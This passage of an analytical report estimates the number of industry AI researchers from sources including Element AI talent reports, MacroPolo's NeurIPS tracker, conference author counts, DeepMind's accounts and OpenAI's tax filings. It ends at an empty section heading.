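Unlike the LinkedIn counts, the author count in the 2019 report is broken down by sector. According to a second-hand summary by Python Programming Learning Circle, 77% of authors were in academia and 23% in industry. If those shares hold for all 22,400 authors, about 5,150 worked in industry in 2018. However, Element AI may have calculated the shares from only those authors whose employer it could identify.

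Most of those 5,150 people were probably doing research, at least on the paper that put them in the count. Some were engineers who built software for a project, and some were students on internships. The larger error is the omission of company researchers who had no paper at the 21 conferences in 2018. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that company research staff have fewer incentives to publish than academics do. VentureBeat reports that Element AI acknowledged missing research that private laboratories published outside the conferences, and that all the conferences were in English. If every industry author was a researcher, and half of all industry researchers had a paper at one of the conferences that year, there were about 10,300 industry researchers.

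The report identified about 4,000 authors whose work had a notable impact, or 18% of the total, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. Element AI selected this group, which is closer to frontier research, by citations. If the 23% industry share also held for this group, about 900 of them worked in industry, though companies may well have had a larger share of the most cited papers than of all papers. Citations also take time to build up, so a researcher's best work of 2018 might not have qualified by early 2019.

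### The 2020 report and its 477,956 people

The third report, *Global AI talent report 2020* (Desrosiers, 2020), moved the focus from research to applied work and the technical jobs that support it. It put the talent pool at 477,956 people, with 61% in productization, 38% in engineering and 1% in research. Productization here means taking a system from a laboratory proof of concept to dependable use at full scale.

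Element AI (2020) lists the roles the company added: machine-learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture. Machine-learning engineering presumably makes up the engineering group, and the other two roles make up the productization group. People in technical implementation fit AI systems into a company's existing software, while data architects design the storage and flow of the data those systems need. By the definitions used here, the machine-learning engineers are AI engineers, and many of the data architects belong only to the wider talent pool.

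The new total is 13 times the previous one. The research group accounts for about 4,800 people and the added roles for roughly 473,000. Real growth could explain only a small part of the increase. If the old LinkedIn count had kept rising by 66% a year, a rate that was already doubtful, it would have reached something over 80,000 by October 2020, when the new report came out. The remaining 400,000 or so people have to come from the wider definition. The report includes a warning that its measures were new and its scope much wider than before.

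The break is even clearer in the figures for researchers alone. The 2020 report counted 4,800 researchers, but it included only people in research roles in industry. The first two reports had introduced their LinkedIn pools as researchers or qualified specialists, and the second pool had 36,524 people. Most of the earlier doctorate holders must have been academics or have moved to one of the other categories. If the two figures covered the same kind of people, the field would have lost 87% of its researchers in under two years, while Element AI described the supply of talent as growing significantly.

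Element AI's 2018 count was less than a thirteenth of Tencent's total of 300,000. Its 2020 count was more than one and a half times Tencent's total, because Element AI had started to include the sort of practitioners that Tencent had counted from the beginning.

The figure of 4,800 researchers is rough, because the published share of 1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, or about 2,400 to 7,200 people. It also depends heavily on how the report separated research from engineering. If only 3% of the roughly 182,000 people in the engineering group mainly worked on new methods, counting them as researchers would add nearly 5,500 people and more than double the total. Companies often give such people engineering titles, so an error of that size is plausible. The report's conclusion that few people in the AI industry do fundamental research still holds, since even 10,000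 researchers would be only about 2% of the pool.

At the same time, Element AI switched its measure of published research from authors at conferences to authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The company argued that conferences have limited seats and do not fully capture the growth of the field, and that arXiv includes more work on applied methods. The general point is reasonable, though seats limit attendance rather than authorship, which depends on how many papers a conference accepts. But arXiv has a lower bar for inclusion, and its author count also grows when existing researchers start posting papers there, so it cannot continue the series from the 21 conferences.

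### Which figures to use

| Figure | Whom it covers | Use in estimating industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 (2017) | People active at AI conferences over seven years | None |
| 22,064 (2018) and 36,524 (2019) | People on LinkedIn with a doctorate, AI terms and coding skills | Only with outside values for precision, industry share, research share and coverage |
| About 90,000 (2018) | A looser LinkedIn search with unclear conditions | None |
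| About 5,400 (2018 report) | Experts at what were probably three conferences, in all sectors | A check on the size of the publishing elite |
| About 5,150 (for 2018) | Industry authors at 21 conferences | A starting point, divided by the share of industry researchers who published there |
| 477,956 (2020) | Technical staff across the AI industry | The size of the talent pool |
| About 4,800 (2020) | People in industry research roles | A low estimate, because it leaves out researchers with engineering titles |

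The two most useful figures, 5,150 for 2018 and 4,800 for 2020, are close, but they do not confirm each other, because one covers people who published in a given year and the other covers people whose profiles showed a research role. They should also differ by two years of growth. An analyst who treated them as a single series would conclude that industry research shrank slightly between 2018 and 2020.

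The only growth figures with a reasonably steady definition are those for conference authors from 2015 to 2018, which average about 11% a year. They cover all sectors, so applying them to companies assumes that industry's share of authors stayed the same, which it probably did not over the longer run. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that the share of deep-learning papers with at least one company author rose from about zero in 2006 to 40% in 2014. If this shift toward industry continued, the number of industry authors grew faster than 11% a year.

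## Counting conference authors, and what MacroPolo measured

An author count starts from the names on published papers, so it doesn't depend on how people describe their own skills. The analyst chooses conferences or journals and a period, collects the authors' names, merges entries that belong to the same person, and assigns each person an employer and a country. Each of these steps can change the total. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, used the same kind of list in its Global AI Talent Tracker to find out where leading researchers had studied and where they worked. It did not estimate how many AI researchers there were in the world.

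### From papers to people

The choice of conferences has the largest effect on the count. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers papers from 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023, with almost 900,000 different author names. Of these, 36.3%, or around 325,000, had a paper at one of 24 conferences in AI and related fields. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) counts 18,060 people at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. The 325,000 figure is 18 times as large because it covers eight times as many conferences and nearly five times as many years.

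Coverage can change even when a count uses the same conference every year, because the conference can grow. NeurIPS, one of the three that Hagendorff and Meding used, accepted 1,011 papers in 2018, according to MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open*. It accepted 1,428 in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. Between 2019 and 2022 the acceptance rate rose from 21.6% to 25.6%, which multiplied the number of accepted papers by about 1.2. Growth in submissions multiplied it by another 1.6. The extra submissions could reflect more researchers, more papers per researcher, or people choosing NeurIPS over another conference.

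The length of the period also affects the count, because most researchers do not publish at a given set of conferences every year. Hagendorff and Meding collected 41,939 author entries from 10,807 papers and merged them into 18,060 people. That is an average of 2.3 papers each, so on average a person published in at most 2.3 of the five years. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 50% chance of publishing in any year, independently of other years. A one-year count would include about 500 of them, a two-year count 750 and a three-year count 875. A longer period also includes more people who have since left research. MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* counts 15,616 NeurIPS authors over ten years, about four times the number in 2018 alone.

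Matching authors by name may count someone who uses initials on some papers as two people, or two people with the same name as one. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counted authors at leading AI companies using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. Within a company and year, about 2% of the authors were repeats of a name under a different identifier, rising to between 3% and 6% at Chinese companies. That error is small, but shared names are a bigger problem in a worldwide list like that of Miserocchi and colleagues, which treats each full name as one person.

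ETO's *Documentation* describes a research database in which 21% of articles have no author data. The database covers all of science, and the share is probably smaller for AI conference papers.

Errors in assigning employers can be much larger. OpenAlex had missed many of OpenAI's papers, and when Cottier and colleagues corrected the records, the company's average number of authors per year rose from 16 to 31. Hagendorff and Meding searched papers for a fixed list of company names, which includes the Vector Institute, a Canadian non-profit, but not OpenAI or Baidu.

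Authors who work for both a university and a company do not always list both affiliations, a limitation that Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge. In a more recent analysis of NeurIPS, AI World found that many leading authors combined an academic role with a position at a major AI laboratory. An analyst who uses only the first affiliation on a paper will put some of these people in the wrong sector. Interns can also be misclassified, because a doctoral student who spends a summer at a company may name it on the resulting paper, which often appears after the student has returned to university.

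Assigning researchers to countries differently can change national totals but not the world total. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) counts a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution, because Microsoft is headquartered in the United States.

### How MacroPolo built its sample

MacroPolo released the first Global AI Talent Tracker in June 2020, and *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) summarises it. The tracker covered researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, which accepted 1,428 of 6,614 submissions. According to the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee recorded where each researcher had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked at the time.

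They did this for a sample of 675 of the roughly 5,000 authors. Accounts differ on how they drew the sample. *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a random selection of authors. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post, describes about 700 authors from a random selection of papers. If the second account is right, and NeurIPS papers had about 3.9 authors each, the 675 people came from only about 170 papers. This would make the results less precise, since people who write a paper together often work at the same place.

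Looking people up one by one gives better career histories than software that reads addresses, but it depends on what each person has put online. For its 2019 study, MacroPolo used the country of a person's secondary school as a stand-in for their country of origin, or the country of their first degree if the school was unknown. It left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they had studied. Company researchers with no personal web page are probably harder to trace than professors, so a study that drops untraceable people may understate industry's share.

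The sample also includes graduate students. MacroPolo calculated that if all international students left the United States, the country would lose more than 60% of its student authors and nearly 20% of its authors overall. Students therefore made up somewhat less than a third of the authors at American institutions. A count of industry researchers would have to exclude nearly all of these students.

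MacroPolo's update, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), used the 2,671 papers from the December 2022 conference. The conference's own fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2022) lists 2,905 accepted papers, probably because it includes other tracks, such as papers from journals. Comparing MacroPolo's 2019 figure with the fact sheet's 2022 figure would overstate the growth in papers by about 9%.

MacroPolo has since closed and said in its farewell notice that it will publish no new work. Another publisher released a later "version 3.0" of the tracker.

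### The "top 20%" and the "top 2%"

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. The figure appears to come from the conference's acceptance rate, which is the share of submitted papers that are accepted, not the share of researchers who get in. *Global AI Talent Flows* quotes MacroPolo's count of 15,920 people who submitted papers in 2019. If about 5,000 of them had a paper accepted, 31% of submitters succeeded. A person's chance of success is higher than a single paper's because most papers have several authors and some people submit several papers. Neither figure includes researchers who submitted nothing to NeurIPS that year.

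Dividing 5,000 authors by 20% to get 25,000 AI researchers worldwide would therefore be a mistake. With the same method, the estimate would rise by about 87% between 2019 and 2022, in line with the number of accepted papers, even if the number of researchers had not changed.

For NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo also defined a smaller elite group, the 113 people who wrote the 30 papers chosen for oral presentation. Those papers were about 0.6% of more than 4,800 submissions, and MacroPolo called the group the top 1%. The 2022 update refers to the top 2%. This fits the 184 oral presentations in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, which were 1.9% of submissions. If MacroPolo again used oral presentations, its 2022 elite group came from a share of submissions about three times as large as in 2018.

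Reviewers may also be unable to rank papers this finely. Miserocchi and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2014 in which a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that reviewers' ratings of the papers accepted that year had little correlation with the papers' later impact. NeurIPS authors are still a reasonable sample of serious machine-learning researchers, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the best fifth of a known population.

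### How precise a share from 675 people is

MacroPolo's published results are mostly shares, such as the finding that nearly 60% of the 2019 group worked at American institutions. If the team had drawn people one by one at random, the standard error of a share *p* from a sample of *n* people would be:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

For a share of 60% and a sample of 675, the standard error is the square root of 0.24 ÷ 675, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.7 points, so the true share among all NeurIPS authors would probably lie between about 56% and 64%. For a share of 10%, the margin is 2.3 points. The true margins would be about 7% narrower because the sample included more than an eighth of all the authors.

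Sampling whole papers would widen the margins of error. The usual correction multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Here *m* is the number of authors per paper and *r* measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (always the same answer). With 3.9 authors per paper and an *r* of 0.5, the variance is 2.45 times as large and the margin grows from 3.7 to 5.8 points. If each paper's authors all worked in the same country, *r* would be 1 and the margin would be 7.3 points. *r* depends on the question, since co-authors are more likely to share a current employer than a country of birth.

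Shares within smaller groups are much less certain. If 200 of the 675 people worked in industry, a share of about half of them would have a margin of 6.9 points, even before correcting for co-authors. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* warns that the sample for the Middle East contains fewer than 35 people, which implies a margin of at least 17 points for a share of one half. In MacroPolo's earlier study of ten years of authors, the margin likewise rose from 10% for the number who had studied in China to 23% for the number of those who worked in the United States.

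Estimates of change over time are subject to the errors of both samples. MacroPolo reports that 42% of the 2022 group worked outside their country of origin, down 13 points from 2019, although the 53% it published for 2019 in 2020 implies a fall of 11. If both samples had 675 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, or 8 with the correction for co-authors. A fall of 11 or 13 points exceeds both margins, so it is probably real, at least among people who published at NeurIPS.

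Multiplying such a share by the number of authors gives an estimated number of people. If a quarter of the sample worked for companies, so would about 1,250 of the 5,000 authors, give or take 160 before any correction for co-authors. But this estimate would cover only company authors at one conference in one year, and dividing it by a rough guess at coverage would add far more uncertainty than the sampling did.

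### Industry's share of papers and of people

Most published figures on industry's role in AI research count papers, and usually treat a paper as industry work if at least one author lists a company affiliation. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, Science, 2023) found that the share of such papers at leading AI conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

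The corporate share is lower in databases that cover all kinds of AI publications. The AI Index for 2019 found that academic papers made up 85% of American AI publications in 2018, 90% of European ones and 92% of Chinese ones. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites a corporate share of 19.2% in the United States from the 2021 edition. These figures are compatible with the 38%, because companies can concentrate their publishing on the leading conferences.

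Even counts of the same conference differ widely. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collects several informal studies of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They put industry's share of papers at 20–25% in 2017 and 45% in 2018, while a count of ICML and NeurIPS together gives 22.2% for 2019. Companies can't have doubled their share in one year and lost the gain the next, so most of the difference must come from how each analyst identified company papers. A yearly series should therefore come from a single study. For 2015 to 2019, Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of papers with both company and university authors grew by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share with only company authors stayed flat.

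Papers with both company and university authors can be common in natural language processing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers had at least one company author, but only 2.68% had company authors and nobody from a university. About nine in ten industry papers were therefore collaborations with universities. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found company authors on 44% of a random sample of 100 papers at EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in the field. That share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the growth in industry papers at EMNLP had been unusually strong, so it is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

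Because so many papers are collaborations, industry's share of authors is smaller than its share of papers. Suppose that 38% of papers have a company author, that nine in ten of those are collaborations, as in language processing, and that every paper has four authors. Companies then supply 12% of the names if each collaboration has one company author, 21% if it has two, and 29% if it has three. Element AI's figure of 23% of authors in industry in 2018 is within this range. But the calculation counts a person once for each paper, so it gives industry's share of distinct people only if company and university authors average about the same number of papers.

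Miserocchi and colleagues counted people by matching about 150,000 computer science authors to online career profiles. Among those with doctorates, 39% of the 2005 graduates were working in industry three years later, compared with 53% of the 2020 graduates. The article in Science gives a steeper rise for new doctorates in AI from North American universities, with 21% going to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Both series describe new graduates, and the industry share of all researchers changes more slowly because it includes people who graduated earlier. Neither series can replace a yearly industry share of authors, but they make a constant share of 23% from 2012 to 2022 hard to defend.

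### Company work that author counts miss

Researchers tend to publish less after they join a large company. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with authors who moved to tenure-track academic posts. Five years after the move, the company group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the academic group's. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from public research as a result. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because people may publish more than usual just before a move to get hired.

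A 46% fall in papers need not remove 46% of researchers from an author count. If everyone publishes half as often, many people still appear in any given year, and most will appear over several years. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who moved to the large companies became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others cited. This suggests that most kept publishing something, which favours counting over several years. The study can't show how many company researchers had never published, because it starts from people who had.

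Author lists also omit some of the people who did the work. A count of researchers can leave out AI engineers, but it is too low if it misses people who devised new methods. Miserocchi and colleagues found that graduates with more AI papers were more likely to start as research scientists and less likely to start as engineers. Author counts therefore include people with research titles more reliably than people who do research under another title.

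Author counts also depend on where and how a company publishes. OpenAI described GPT-2, its 2019 language model, in a six-author report on its own blog, which a count of conference papers leaves out. The 2020 paper on its successor, GPT-3, had 31 authors, including Jack Clark, then the company's policy director. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex did not at first link that paper to OpenAI. They also had to leave Anthropic, founded in 2021, out of their publication figures because it was too new, although by mid-2023 they estimated that only two models had needed more computing power to train than one of Anthropic's.

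Some laboratories also became less open around the end of the period. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but published nothing about it until March 2023, and even then withheld the model's size and training method. The effect of this secrecy on author counts is hard to measure because OpenAlex lost one of its main sources in May 2021, and Cottier and colleagues found that it had fewer papers for 2021 and especially 2022. A fall in a company's authors in those years could therefore come from secrecy, missing records or both. Either would make an author count understate the growth in researchers.

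## What the laboratories disclosed about their staff

A laboratory's own staff count includes people who never publish, and it avoids much of the guesswork in searching profiles or matching authors' names. But companies gave out such figures irregularly, often in an interview or a job advertisement, and mostly for the whole staff rather than researchers alone. In the table below, only DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has figures spread over most of the period. A dash means the table has no dated figure, though the laboratory may have given one.

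| Laboratory | Date | Number | Who is included | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Early 2014 | About 100 | All staff | Executive's statement, made in 2017 |
| | Mid-2014 | 70 | All staff | Company job listing, from 2016 |
| | December 2016 | Over 350 | All staff | Company job listing |
| | April 2017 | 250 | Scientists | Executive's statement |
| | December 2017 | Over 700 | All staff | Executive's statement |
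| | 2019 | 838 | LinkedIn profiles | Press report |
| | December 2020 | About 1,000 | All staff | Press report |
| | Late 2021 | Over 1,000 | All staff | Press report |
| | 2022 | 1,567 or 1,721 | All staff | Commercial data |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Everyone employed during the year | Tax filing |
| | January 2023 | 375 | All staff | Website that gives no origin |
| Tencent AI Lab | Undated | Over 70 doctorate holders and over 300 engineers | Technical staff | Company's description of itself |
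| Google Brain | – | – | – | – |
| Facebook AI Research | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft Research | – | – | – | – |
| Baidu | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic (founded in 2021) | – | – | – | – |

### DeepMind's growth from 2014 to 2022

Most of the early figures appear in Business Insider's December 2017 article *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in a radio interview that the company had grown from around 100 people when it was bought to over 700. A year earlier, a job listing on DeepMind's website had put the total at over 350, up from 70 two and a half years before.

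These accounts of DeepMind's staff in 2014 don't quite agree. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so the listing puts the staff at 70 several months after Hassabis's 100. One of the numbers is probably imprecise. The difference of 30 people hardly affects a total over the decade, but it does affect the estimated growth rate up to the end of 2016, which is about 54% a year using Hassabis's figure and about 90% using the listing's.

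The only figure for research staff comes from a Financial Times interview with Hassabis. *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (Murrell, 2017) quotes him as saying that DeepMind had hired "250 of the world's best scientists". If the staff grew steadily from 350 to 700 during 2017, DeepMind had about 440 people in April, and about 57% of them were scientists. Business Insider also reports that over 400 of the 700 people at the end of the year had doctorates, which is again about 57%. The match may be a coincidence, since not everyone with a doctorate does research and the 250 scientists hired may include some who had already left.

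Growth then slowed. In December 2020, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, citing CNBC, put DeepMind's staff at around 1,000 worldwide, and Synced's *Alphabet Pledges to Keep Funding AI Subsidiary DeepMind* (2020) gave the same number. The increase from 700 three years earlier averages about 13% a year. In October 2021, TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) still gave around 1,000, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gave over 1,000. Journalists may have repeated an old round number, so the lack of change is weak evidence that hiring had stopped.

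The only figures for DeepMind in 2022 come from commercial sources. SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics (2024)* (2024) gives 1,567 people without an explanation. *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives 2,068 for 2023, an increase of 347, which implies 1,721 in 2022. Revelio Labs describes that increase as 2.0%, but it is 20%, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Taken at face value, the two 2022 figures imply growth of 25% to 31% a year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2022. Part of that acceleration could come from the change of source.

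### What DeepMind's accounts measure

Analysts have tried to work out DeepMind's staff numbers from the annual accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company behind the laboratory, but the accounts give no headcount. DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, explains that the workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies" (Alphabet is Google's parent). Those companies pay the staff and charge DeepMind for their work, and the accounts report this charge only as a sum of money.

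DeepMind's "staff costs and other related costs" include travel, office hardware and software, and presumably pay in shares, as well as payroll, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. They came to £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* gives about £200 million for 2017. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reports that the cost nearly doubled again to £398 million in 2018, and The Standard gives £468 million for 2019.

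Staff costs for 2020 were most likely £473 million, though published figures conflict. TechTalks gives £467 million for 2020, ITPro dates the £473 million to 2019, and SignHouse describes a rise from £467 million to £473 million. The lower figure must belong to 2019, because The Standard published its £468 million before the 2020 accounts existed. The competing figures differ by only about 1%. Staff costs then rose to £969.4 million in 2021 and fell to £594.5 million in 2022.

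DeepMind's revenue is also a poor guide to its size. TechTalks reports that revenue rose from £265 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, while staff costs barely moved. The customers are other Alphabet companies, and according to the 2022 accounts, DeepMind sets its fee by adding a margin to its expenses. Revenue calculated this way can't serve as an independent check on costs.

### Cost per head

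Dividing the 2019 cost by the reported staff gives:

**£468 million ÷ 1,000 people = £468,000 per person**

eFinancialCareers made a similar calculation for the previous year. It divided about £400 million by the 838 people who listed DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn, and got around £478,000. This is the cost to the company, including travel and pension contributions, so it is not what an average employee earned.

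The £468,000 is uncertain, even though the two results are similar. The headcount of 1,000 was reported at the end of 2020, a year after the period covered by the costs ended. If the average headcount in 2019 was closer to 838, the cost per person was about £558,000. The headcount is also worldwide, whereas the company had no branches outside the United Kingdom, according to its 2022 accounts. The accounts don't show whether the recharges include everyone who worked for DeepMind abroad.

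Holding the cost at £468,000 and dividing it into each year's total gives the implied staff below.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Implied staff at £468,000 each | Reported staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £44.2m | 94 | – |
| 2016 | £104.7m | 224 | Over 350 in December |
| 2017 | About £200m | 427 | Over 700 in December |
| 2018 | £398m | 850 | – |
| 2019 | £468m | 1,000 | 838 LinkedIn profiles |
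| 2020 | Probably £473m | 1,011 | About 1,000 in December |
| 2021 | £969.4m | 2,071 | Over 1,000 |
| 2022 | £594.5m | 1,270 | 1,567 or 1,721 |

The match around 2019 and 2020 does not test the method, because the cost per person was calculated from those same figures. For 2017, the method implies a staff of 427, well below the average of about 525 for that year. The average is a fairer comparison than the 700 at the end of the year because costs cover the whole year. For 2021, the method gives about twice the number in press reports.

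The result for 2022 is the clearest failure. With a fixed cost per person, staff must fall in exact proportion to costs:

**£594.5 million ÷ £969.4 million = 0.61**

The Decoder's *DeepMind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease* reports the fall in costs correctly, but DeepMind's reported staff numbers rose between 2021 and 2022. A reader could easily mistake the lower costs for mass redundancies, since a 39% cut in staff would have meant losing about 800 people in a year. The company's directors attributed the lower expenses to "a reduction in staff costs including stock based compensation and other related charges". Pay in shares can vary greatly with the size and timing of awards, even if nobody joins or leaves. If DeepMind had employed 1,721 people in both years, the cost per person would have fallen from about £563,000 to £345,000.

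Some costs may also have moved from one line of the accounts to another. Staff costs fell by £375 million in 2022, but total administration expenses fell by only £244 million, because all other administration expenses rose by £131 million for reasons not given in the accounts.

Later years confirm that recharges are a poor measure of headcount. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) show staff costs rising again in 2023, by 39% to £826.2 million, while Revelio Labs' count of DeepMind staff rose by about 20%. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show administration expenses falling by a fifth, which the directors attribute to lower recharges from other Alphabet companies. Yet the number of people working under Hassabis rose from 2,500 in early 2023 to 5,600 in early 2025, according to The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025).

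The costs can still help fill a gap between years with known headcounts. The table has no staff figure for 2015. Assuming a cost of £286,000 per person (the 2017 costs divided by the staff at the end of 2017) gives 155 people for that year, and assuming £468,000 gives 94. Growth at a steady rate from 70 people in mid-2014 to 350 in December 2016 would have given about 130 in mid-2015, which is within that range.

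### OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI began as an American non-profit, and such organisations report their staff numbers to the tax authorities every year on Form 990. OpenAI's return for 2016 lists 52 people, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI companies. The count covers everyone employed during the calendar year, including people who left before December. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and was still growing quickly, so the count is probably only slightly higher than the year-end headcount. The count also includes any office staff and managers.

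OpenAI's filings stopped being useful for counting staff after it moved its work into a commercial affiliate, OpenAI LP, which employed the laboratory's staff and did not have to file *Form 990*. The non-profit reported in its 2020 filing, reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes non-profits' tax returns, that it had contributed assets to OpenAI LP, which it controlled. It listed 11 employees on that form and 2 on the form for 2023. Treating these numbers as the laboratory's headcount would suggest that OpenAI had shrunk by almost four-fifths by 2020, the year its paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors.

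For the end of the period, Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* gives a headcount of 375 in January 2023, but the page doesn't give a source. It lists the figure under the non-profit, which had 2 employees that year, so the figure must cover the whole laboratory.

OpenAI's projected spending provides a rough check on its headcount. Epoch AI quotes a press report that the company expected to spend $89.31 million on staff in 2022, or about $238,000 per person for a staff of 375. The true cost per person was probably higher, because a growing company's average headcount over the year is smaller than its headcount at the end. A staff of 1,000 would mean only $89,000 each, too little for a San Francisco laboratory that competed with Google for staff, while a staff of 100 would mean almost $900,000 each. The check therefore supports a headcount in the hundreds but can't distinguish 300 from 400.

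The figures imply that OpenAI's staff grew by about 39% a year between 2016 and January 2023. At a steady rate, it would have had about 100 people at the end of 2018 and 190 at the end of 2020. These two numbers are interpolations, and the actual headcounts could have been quite different, since the staff doubled again to about 770 by November 2023.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft Research were divisions of much larger companies. A company's total staff figure is useless for estimating the size of its research division, because it includes employees in advertising sales, data centres and every other part of the business.

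The table gives no estimate for Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in April 2023, because the uncertainty is too large. The Information reported that 2,500 people worked under Hassabis in early 2023. That figure may include Brain, but it could equally describe DeepMind just before the merger, in which case it can't be used to estimate Brain. If it does include Brain, subtracting DeepMind's 1,567 or 1,721 people in 2022 leaves about 780 to 930, while subtracting Revelio Labs' 2023 count of 2,068 leaves only about 430. DeepMind's accounts don't settle the question, as the directors state only that the merger had no effect on the company's operations.

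Tencent AI Lab said it had over 70 people with doctorates and over 300 engineers. If the two groups don't overlap, the laboratory had at least 370 technical staff, 19% of them with doctorates, compared with about 57% of all staff at DeepMind. Neither a doctorate nor a job title is enough to identify a researcher, so the number of researchers could be almost anywhere between 70 and 370.

For the other large companies, the most useful figure is still the Tencent white paper's estimate that six companies, including Google and IBM, had 5,000 to 8,500 people in their research teams. Because this is a combined total, it doesn't provide separate figures for the Microsoft Research, Facebook AI Research and Baidu rows. The average is 830 to 1,400 people per company, but there is no reason to think the teams were equal in size.

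Anthropic matters much less for a total over the decade because it was founded in 2021. Even if it had employed 100 researchers from its first day until the end of 2022, they would have contributed at most 200 researcher-years.

### Epoch AI's staff database

Epoch AI has tried to make such figures comparable. Its *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) announced a free database of companies' revenue, funding, computing costs, product use and staff. The database focuses on developers that train their own models as a core part of their business. Epoch AI has no formal rule for choosing them but gives priority to companies near the frontier or with the largest commercial role. The documentation lists 11 companies and 51 staff records, 16 of which name a division.

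The Epoch AI team looks for full-time, permanent staff and tries to exclude groups such as part-time data contractors. It takes numbers from companies, their executives and established news outlets, and leaves out commercial databases so that anyone can check the sources. Each record has two dates, one for the staff count and one for the report it came from. Recording both dates would have prevented the error of dividing one year's costs by the next year's staff. The team also rates each record as "Confident" or "Likely", depending on how credible and specific the source is.

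The rules can't make the underlying reports consistent. The database dates OpenAI's figure of 52 to 31 December 2016, but the tax form behind it counts everyone employed at any time in the year, including part-time staff. Epoch AI acknowledges that staff numbers are not always measured the same way and warns against treating any single record as completely reliable.

An AI division's headcount is not directly comparable with a whole company's. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and accountants, while a division of Google can rely on lawyers and recruiters elsewhere in Google who don't appear in the division's count. Suppose an independent company and a division each have 300 technical staff and need 100 support staff. The independent company reports 400 employees. If the division borrows 80 of its support staff from the parent company, it reports 320, so the independent company looks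 25% larger even though the technical teams are the same size.

Quartz reports that in 2016 DeepMind paid a management service fee of £41.1 million for property and for running its computer systems, among other things. Some of the people who did that work were probably on another Alphabet company's staff list.

Headcounts can also be too low. Epoch AI points out that a count of a company's main AI division may leave out employees who work on AI research or products elsewhere in the company. Companies also differ in what they outsource, so a laboratory that pays a contractor to label its data will report fewer staff than one that hires people to do it.

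### Why commercial counts are often higher

Market-research firms such as PitchBook and LeadIQ sell staff estimates that often exceed the figures in press reports. The reason is uncertain because these firms rarely publish their full methods. Their sources can include LinkedIn profiles, company surveys and earlier news stories. Profiles would inflate a count if people still listed a former employer as their current one, or if interns and contractors listed the laboratory as their employer. Epoch AI's rule of counting only permanent, full-time staff would exclude many of these people.

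The press figure can also be too low because it is out of date. Reporters were still saying DeepMind had around 1,000 staff in October 2021, ten months after that number first appeared. When a laboratory is growing rapidly, a commercial firm that updates its count every month will report a higher number than a newspaper that repeats last year's, even if both counts were correct when collected.

Commercial counts are sometimes lower. Revelio Labs counts 3,678 DeepMind employees in 2025, about a third fewer than the 5,600 The Information gave in March of that year. One likely reason is that the merged laboratory absorbed Google staff who still listed Google as their employer. Profile counts may therefore be too high for independent companies and too low for divisions of large ones. Combining counts for both in one series would exaggerate the size of OpenAI and Anthropic relative to Google's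 laboratories.

### Adding up the named laboratories

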